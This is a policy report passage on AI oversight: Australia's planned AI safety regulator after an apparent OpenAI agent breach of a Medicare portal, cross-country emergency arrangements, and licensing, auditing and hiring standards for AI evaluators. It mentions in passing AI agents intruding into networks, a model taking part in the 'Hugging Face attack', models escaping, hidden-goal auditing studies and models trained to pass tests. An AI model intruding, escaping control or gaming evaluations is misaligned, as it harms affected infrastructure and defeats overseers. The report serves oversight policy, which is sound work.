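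In 2024 an Australian Senate committee recommended a dedicated AI law that would treat general-purpose models as high-risk, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. In their *Dissenting report*, opposition senators McGrath and Reynolds accepted that AI was a major policy challenge but did not want safeguards to limit its opportunities. Before the 2025 election, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety asked for a safety institute and mandatory guardrails for developers. The government created the institute but dropped ten planned mandatory guardrails and a promised expert advisory body, according to Region (2026).

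The Medicare breach helped change the Australian government's position. On 10 November 2026 it announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the regulator could penalise companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review, including one to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

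None of this is law yet. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027 and has not defined "rapidly" in hours. Australian police had not opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI by November, because they had received no formal report of a crime.

The committee's final report, due on 30 November, made 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes three that would matter in an emergency:

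- Evaluators based inside AI companies would have "employee-like access" to their systems.
- Companies that train models overseas could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.
- Regulators could not use certain information from a company's mandatory reports to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently.

The second recommendation is the most important for a country that imports its models. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model that was not on sale in Australia. A law that covered only public products, or only training in Australia, would not have applied to it. Foreign institutes could monitor such models for Australia only if they had access themselves, and American developers currently give CAISI access voluntarily.

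Australia has some influence over these companies. The planned rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to be the main customers of large data centres that are awaiting approval. But the government wants that investment, so it may hesitate to impose conditions that could drive the companies away.

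### Compared with the United States

| | United States | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | FBI and CISA share the work on cyberattacks; nobody clearly leads on loss of control | The province leads locally; Public Safety Canada coordinates federal help; no AI lead known | A minister for each listed hazard; emergency management minister by default for new ones |
| What AI developers must report | Serious incidents, under some state laws; no general federal duty | No AI-specific duty known | Nothing AI-specific yet; government plans a duty |
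| What states or provinces have agreed | To lend one another staff and equipment after disasters; no AI emergency agreement known | A general emergency management framework with the federal government; no AI emergency agreement known | National cyber incident arrangements; no AI emergency agreement known |

Australia's framework is the clearest about who leads, because it sets a default lead for events that nobody planned for. Canada and the United States could easily do the same. The Canadian cabinet, for example, could name a department to lead on AI incidents that no existing plan covers, without changing the provinces' powers.

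California and New York are ahead of both countries' national governments on reporting, but their laws may not help people in Ontario or Victoria much. SB 53 lets California's emergency office pass a developer's report to the US federal government but does not mention foreign governments. A warning for Hydro-Québec might therefore have to go through officials in Sacramento, Washington, Ottawa and Quebec City, any of whom could delay it.

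Cooperation between governments within each country is the least developed part of these arrangements. Albanese planned to take his national AI standards to a meeting with state and territory leaders in August, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. At that stage the standards mostly covered data centres, including their electricity, water use and location, so an agreement on them would not establish whom a state energy company should call if an AI agent entered its network.

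If CISA began collecting AI warnings from California and New York, it could forward those about Canadian or Australian infrastructure to duty officers in Ottawa and Canberra, who would call the provinces or states at risk. None of the three countries would need a new regulator, but the arrangement would work only when the AI developer had reported the danger.

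## Professional standards for the people who do the work

A federal duty officer who receives a warning about an AI agent has to trust the person who judged the threat serious. That person may be a tester, an auditor or an engineer, and few laws require any of them to have a qualification. People disagree about whether governments should set standards for this work, and whether they should go as far as licensing, which means forbidding anyone to do the job without official permission.

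### What each role needs

Competence depends mostly on a person's skills, such as designing a test that a model cannot cheat on. Independence depends more on the organisation, because an honest tester may still hesitate if her employer needs the developer's next contract. Professional duties include keeping secrets, disclosing conflicts of interest and reporting danger. These duties can clash, for example when an auditor who has promised confidentiality learns that a model has escaped.

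| Role | Competence | Independence | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, who tests models | Knowledge of model behaviour and of a field such as biology or hacking | Important when the result affects a release | Keep dangerous findings secret; report danger |
| Auditor, who checks a company's controls | Weighing evidence, with help from technical specialists | Essential | Disclose conflicts; admit what the audit did not cover |
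| Incident investigator | Analysing logs and reconstructing what a model did | Essential, from the agencies that responded as well as the developer | Preserve evidence; protect witnesses; share lessons |
| Emergency manager | Running a large operation with poor information | Less important, because elected officials give the orders | Warn people in danger; protect sensitive plans |

Few people could do all four jobs. An accountant can confirm that a company held its safety meetings, but probably cannot tell whether its test for biological weapons risks was any good. A biologist could judge the test but might not notice that the company had left the worst results out of its report.

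### Illinois: annual audits from 2028

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

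The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor without needing an official's approval, and a bad choice would probably matter only if the attorney general later argued in court that the audit did not count.

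Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require them to read it on its premises and can limit the notes they take. Some restrictions make sense because stolen notes could help an attacker, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to check a long series of test results.

The lead auditor signs the report, which must list the audit staff, their conflicts of interest and their methods. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, so the officials who could penalise the company may see less than the auditor did.

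The audit also covers only the part of the Act on safety frameworks and public reports, not the separate part that requires developers to report incidents. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The penalties are modest too. A developer that skipped its audit three years in a row would risk penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the next two. For a company that just met the revenue threshold, the $7 million maximum would be less than 0.5% of three years' revenue.

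### California: a register and a voluntary test

California adopted two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. One, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law must register first.

To register, an auditor supplies contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its procedures. It does not have to pass an exam or have any experience. The state must make clear on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

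At the point of entry, then, California only registers names. But registered auditors take on real obligations. They must:

- put together a team with the knowledge and skills for the particular audit;
- refuse to audit systems or controls they helped to build;
- keep people off an audit if they worked on its subject for the same company in the previous 12 months;
- describe the limits of the audit, including any evidence they could not get;
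- keep their records for at least 10 years.

The state can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register, so it may examine their competence after something has gone wrong. An earlier version of the law would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law stops them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they could start negotiating as soon as the audit ends.

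Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on competence and independence by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accountants have long experience of staying independent from clients who pay them, but their board is less able to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was sound.

BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, supported an earlier version of the bill because it would set clear criteria for independence, transparency and professional conduct. The firm could benefit from official recognition of its work, and even its list of the bill's advantages did not include technical skill.

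The other law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), comes closer to testing competence. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". Applicants must document their qualifications and the methods and benchmarks they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise and are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also set up procedures for suspending designated organisations, for example after a lapse in cybersecurity.

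The agency has not written these criteria yet, and no developer has to hire a designated organisation. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Earlier drafts gave developers a reason to take part, because certification would have helped them defend against injury lawsuits. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. This prevents a weak certificate from shielding a careless company, but it also removes much of the reason to pay for one.

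The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to be fully independent. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run the AI model that helped with its analysis, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by McNerney's office. That model was from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

The credits would probably be acceptable under the Illinois and California rules if they did not depend on METR's findings. Neither state has a rule about the choice of model, though a model might overlook or excuse behaviour that it shares with a closely related one. Investigators could repeat part of the analysis with another company's model and publish any differences in the results.

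### The international standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) address professional standards through the organisations that issue certificates. Their standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management systems, the policies and procedures companies use to manage their AI. In July 2025 ISO published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that audit and certify these systems (ISO, 2025). It adds AI requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess the certifiers.

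Competence is central to the standard. ISO (2025) put a final draft to a vote in February 2025, with clauses on technical competence, how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and the use of outside experts. Other clauses cover conflicts of interest, confidentiality and how long an audit should take. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, published by BSI (2025), explains that the certification market is new and that its staff need specific criteria.

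This is a more serious check than a register, because somebody outside the audit firm assesses it. But the certificate applies to a company's management system, so a developer could have excellent procedures for approving a release and still build a model that escapes.

### The Accord's auditors

The Accord sets a December deadline for hiring external auditors. The White House's statement on the deadline, at least as CNA reported it, includes no required qualifications for the auditors. The table compares the Accord's promise with the other arrangements.

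| Arrangement | Who checks competence beforehand | Must developers use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer that hires the auditor | Yes, if large, from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The auditor itself | No, but auditors of compliance with state law must register from 2029 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, once it has written its criteria | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | An accreditation body, if the certifier seeks accreditation | No |
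| White House Accord | The company that hires the auditor | Only because it promised to |

The Accord does not even keep a register of auditors. A signatory could meet the December deadline by hiring either a leading testing organisation or a consultancy that had never examined a frontier model. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If so, the quality of the auditor will matter more each year.

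The companies could fix much of this themselves. Most of them will probably need an Illinois auditor in 2028, so they could apply the Illinois rules on independence now. They could also publish the auditor's name, the experience of its technical staff and what it was allowed to see. The administration could make these steps a condition of staying in the Accord without action by Congress.

None of these arrangements clearly requires auditors to tell the government if they discover an imminent danger. California protects audit firm employees who report that their firm has broken the auditing rules, but that is a different problem. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require verifiers to warn the Commerce Secretary.

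### Reactor operators

Anyone who works a reactor's controls needs an NRC licence. Candidates take a written exam and an operating test, partly on a simulator. The licence lasts six years and applies to a particular plant, because controls differ from plant to plant. Operators take another operating test every year and a written exam every two years, and have to work a minimum number of shifts to keep the licence active.

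The nearest equivalent at an AI company is the person who decides at night whether a dangerous test should continue. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a choice like this two weeks before the Hugging Face attack and advised that the test could continue. An examiner could replay such incidents on a copy of a company's monitoring system and see when each licence candidate stops the test. The licence would also need to give its holder the authority to stop a test, whatever the launch schedule.

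A licensing exam can test only what the examiners already understand. The operators who misread the Three Mile Island accident were licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but their training had taught them to worry about too much water in the cooling system rather than too little.

Electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979 in response to the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspection teams include staff on loan from other plants, and it accredits training programmes. The institute keeps its ratings confidential so that people will speak openly, but the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

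AI developers could fairly quickly create an institute like the nuclear industry's, and staff from rival companies might notice things a government inspector would miss. Nuclear companies have strong reasons to listen to their institute, because an accident at one plant damages them all and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down. An AI institute with no regulator behind it would have little leverage over a member that ignored its advice.

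### Professional engineers

In the United States and Canada, states and provinces license engineers. Texas began in 1937, after a gas explosion at a school in New London killed about 300 people. An American candidate usually has to earn an accredited degree, work under supervision for about four years and pass two exams. The states use the same national exams to avoid having fifty different standards. States that wanted to license AI auditors could also share national exams.

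Licensing lets a state discipline engineers by revoking their licences. After two walkways collapsed at a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two of the engineers responsible. A licence also gives an engineer support in a dispute with an employer. Under the profession's code of ethics, engineers should put public safety first and notify an appropriate authority if someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life.

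However, most American engineers have no licence, because many states exempt people who work on their own employer's products. A similar exemption from AI licensing would leave out developers' staff, who include most of the experts.

### The software engineering exam

Software engineers have already debated licensing. In 1998, Texas became the first state to recognise their field for licensing. The following year the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, opposed the idea. It thought knowledge in the field was too unsettled for a licence to guarantee reliable software, and that licensing would falsely reassure the public. In 2000 it withdrew from a joint project to define what software engineers should know.

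Engineering societies and the Texas licensing board went on to develop a national software engineering exam, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered it in 2013. When the council announced in 2018 that it would withdraw the exam, 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings, or about 16 each time. Only 19 people had registered for April 2018. The often-quoted total of 81 excludes the last sitting, in April 2019.

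These numbers do not prove that the Association for Computing Machinery was right. Few employers asked for the licence, so few programmers had a reason to take the exam, however good it was. Canadian provinces also license software engineers, but Alberta changed its law in 2023 so that people could call themselves software engineers without a licence.

An exam for AI auditors might have too few candidates even if the law required it. If ten large developers each needed a ten-person audit team, only 100 people nationwide would need to take it, and many would pass in the first year or two, leaving few new candidates. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles small groups of reactor operators by testing them on their own plant. A similar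 approach would probably suit AI better than a general written exam.

### Should governments license people now?

One argument for introducing licensing now is that Illinois audits begin in 2028, and the first firms to do them will set habits that may be hard to change. Licensing would let a state ban an individual who signed a dishonest report, even if she moved to another firm. It could also strengthen the position of employees who want to stop a test. Supporters can add that no profession had complete knowledge when licensing began, and that boards can revise exams as a field develops.

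Opponents of licensing think AI changes too quickly for an exam to stay current. Even AISI did not expect a model to solve its Zero Energy test so soon. If leading specialists can misjudge the field that badly, an exam might reward outdated answers within a year. Licensing could also exclude academics and foreign researchers from a very small pool of experts, and leave the work to large accounting firms that can afford the paperwork.

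The industry group CCIA has argued that no credible system of independent AI auditing exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Its members have an interest in avoiding audits, but the shortage of auditors is real. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise. The shortage is a better argument against a general licence than against audits, because few firms will train auditors until someone has to hire them.

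The objection about unsettled knowledge applies mainly to competence standards. Governments can ban fees that depend on the result, and require people to report imminent danger, before the science of AI is settled. In 1999, the year it rejected licensing software engineers, the Association for Computing Machinery approved a code of ethics with the IEEE Computer Society under which they should disclose dangers to the appropriate authorities. Governments could make similar duties binding for AI evaluators and auditors now and leave general exams until later.

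Licensing may also make sense sooner for a few narrow jobs, such as the lead auditor who signs an Illinois report or the shift leader who can stop a dangerous test. An examiner could simulate the decisions these people make.

### Testing the testers

Governments can check competence without requiring a licence. American medical laboratories must analyse samples without knowing what they contain, and regulators compare the answers. CAISI could do the same with AI by giving several organisations ten models and asking which ones it had secretly trained to misbehave. An organisation guessing at random would classify at least nine models correctly about 1% of the time (11 ÷ 1,024).

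Anthropic researchers tried something similar in 2025, when they trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, while the others could also examine its weights and training data. A failed test may therefore reflect a lack of access rather than skill, so each organisation should take the test with the access it would have in a real audit.

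Shared methods would make evaluators' results easier to compare. If two evaluators reach different conclusions about a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, officials need to know whether the evaluators asked different questions or scored the same answers differently. Some of the questions would have to stay secret, or developers could train their models to pass.

It would also help to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists has promoted a clearinghouse that would assign auditors neutrally. Auditors would then have less reason to please their clients, though the clearinghouse would need a way to keep weak firms off its list.

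Emergency managers need fewer new standards. FEMA already has national qualifications for many emergency jobs, and supervisors sign off the tasks that trainees complete in exercises or real incidents. CISA and FEMA could add tasks such as getting a cloud provider to disconnect a model. An experienced manager needs to know whom to ask about a model and how far to trust the answer, but does not need to know how to train a model.

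### Hiring for government

The Federation of American Scientists' plan for an enlarged CAISI would assign 40–60% of the staff to technical research and 25–35% to security work, including simulated attacks. Under the plan, Congress's auditors would assess the centre after three years, and the National Academies would separately study its scientific quality. These reviews are a sensible precaution because a government evaluator can also be wrong.

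Normal federal hiring is slow, and the pay is low by the standards of AI companies. The main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. Senior scientific posts, which the Federation of American Scientists suggests using, could pay up to $225,700 at some agencies. Frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much. The plan also recommends retention bonuses and two ways around the usual process:

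- direct hire, which lets an agency skip the normal ranking of applicants when it has a severe shortage or critical need;
- the excepted service, a group of jobs that agencies can fill outside the standard competitive system.

Agencies could hire someone within weeks under these rules, but the security clearance may take many months. Testers need one for work involving nuclear weapons designs or secret intelligence. Clearances normally require US citizenship, which rules out many of the foreign researchers at American laboratories. Agencies could give new staff unclassified tests to run until their clearances arrive, and could clear a reserve of outside experts before an emergency.

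Short appointments may attract people who would not give up a private career. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and many non-profits for up to two years, extendable by up to two more. It does not cover employees of for-profit companies, so CAISI could use it to borrow a professor but not an OpenAI engineer. In December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists into government, mostly for two-year terms.

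Sending government staff to work inside companies can also be useful. A tester who spends six months in a laboratory learns how its monitoring works and whom to call at night. But she may start to see the company's problems from its point of view, or hope for a job there. Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on specific matters they handled personally and substantially, but it does not generally stop them from working for that company behind the scenes.

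Shares are a harder problem. Federal employees generally cannot take part in decisions that affect their finances. An engineer who joins CAISI from Anthropic may own shares worth millions of dollars that are difficult to sell. She could not help decide whether to restrict an Anthropic model, and a decision about a competitor might affect her shares as well. She could still write general test methods, train other staff and plan exercises.

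In an emergency, applying conflict-of-interest rules strictly could exclude the people who know the escaped model best. Officials could let the developer's engineers explain how the model works and what might stop it, while someone with no stake in the company decides what to do. The law also allows waivers for some conflicts, and agencies should work out who might need one before an emergency.
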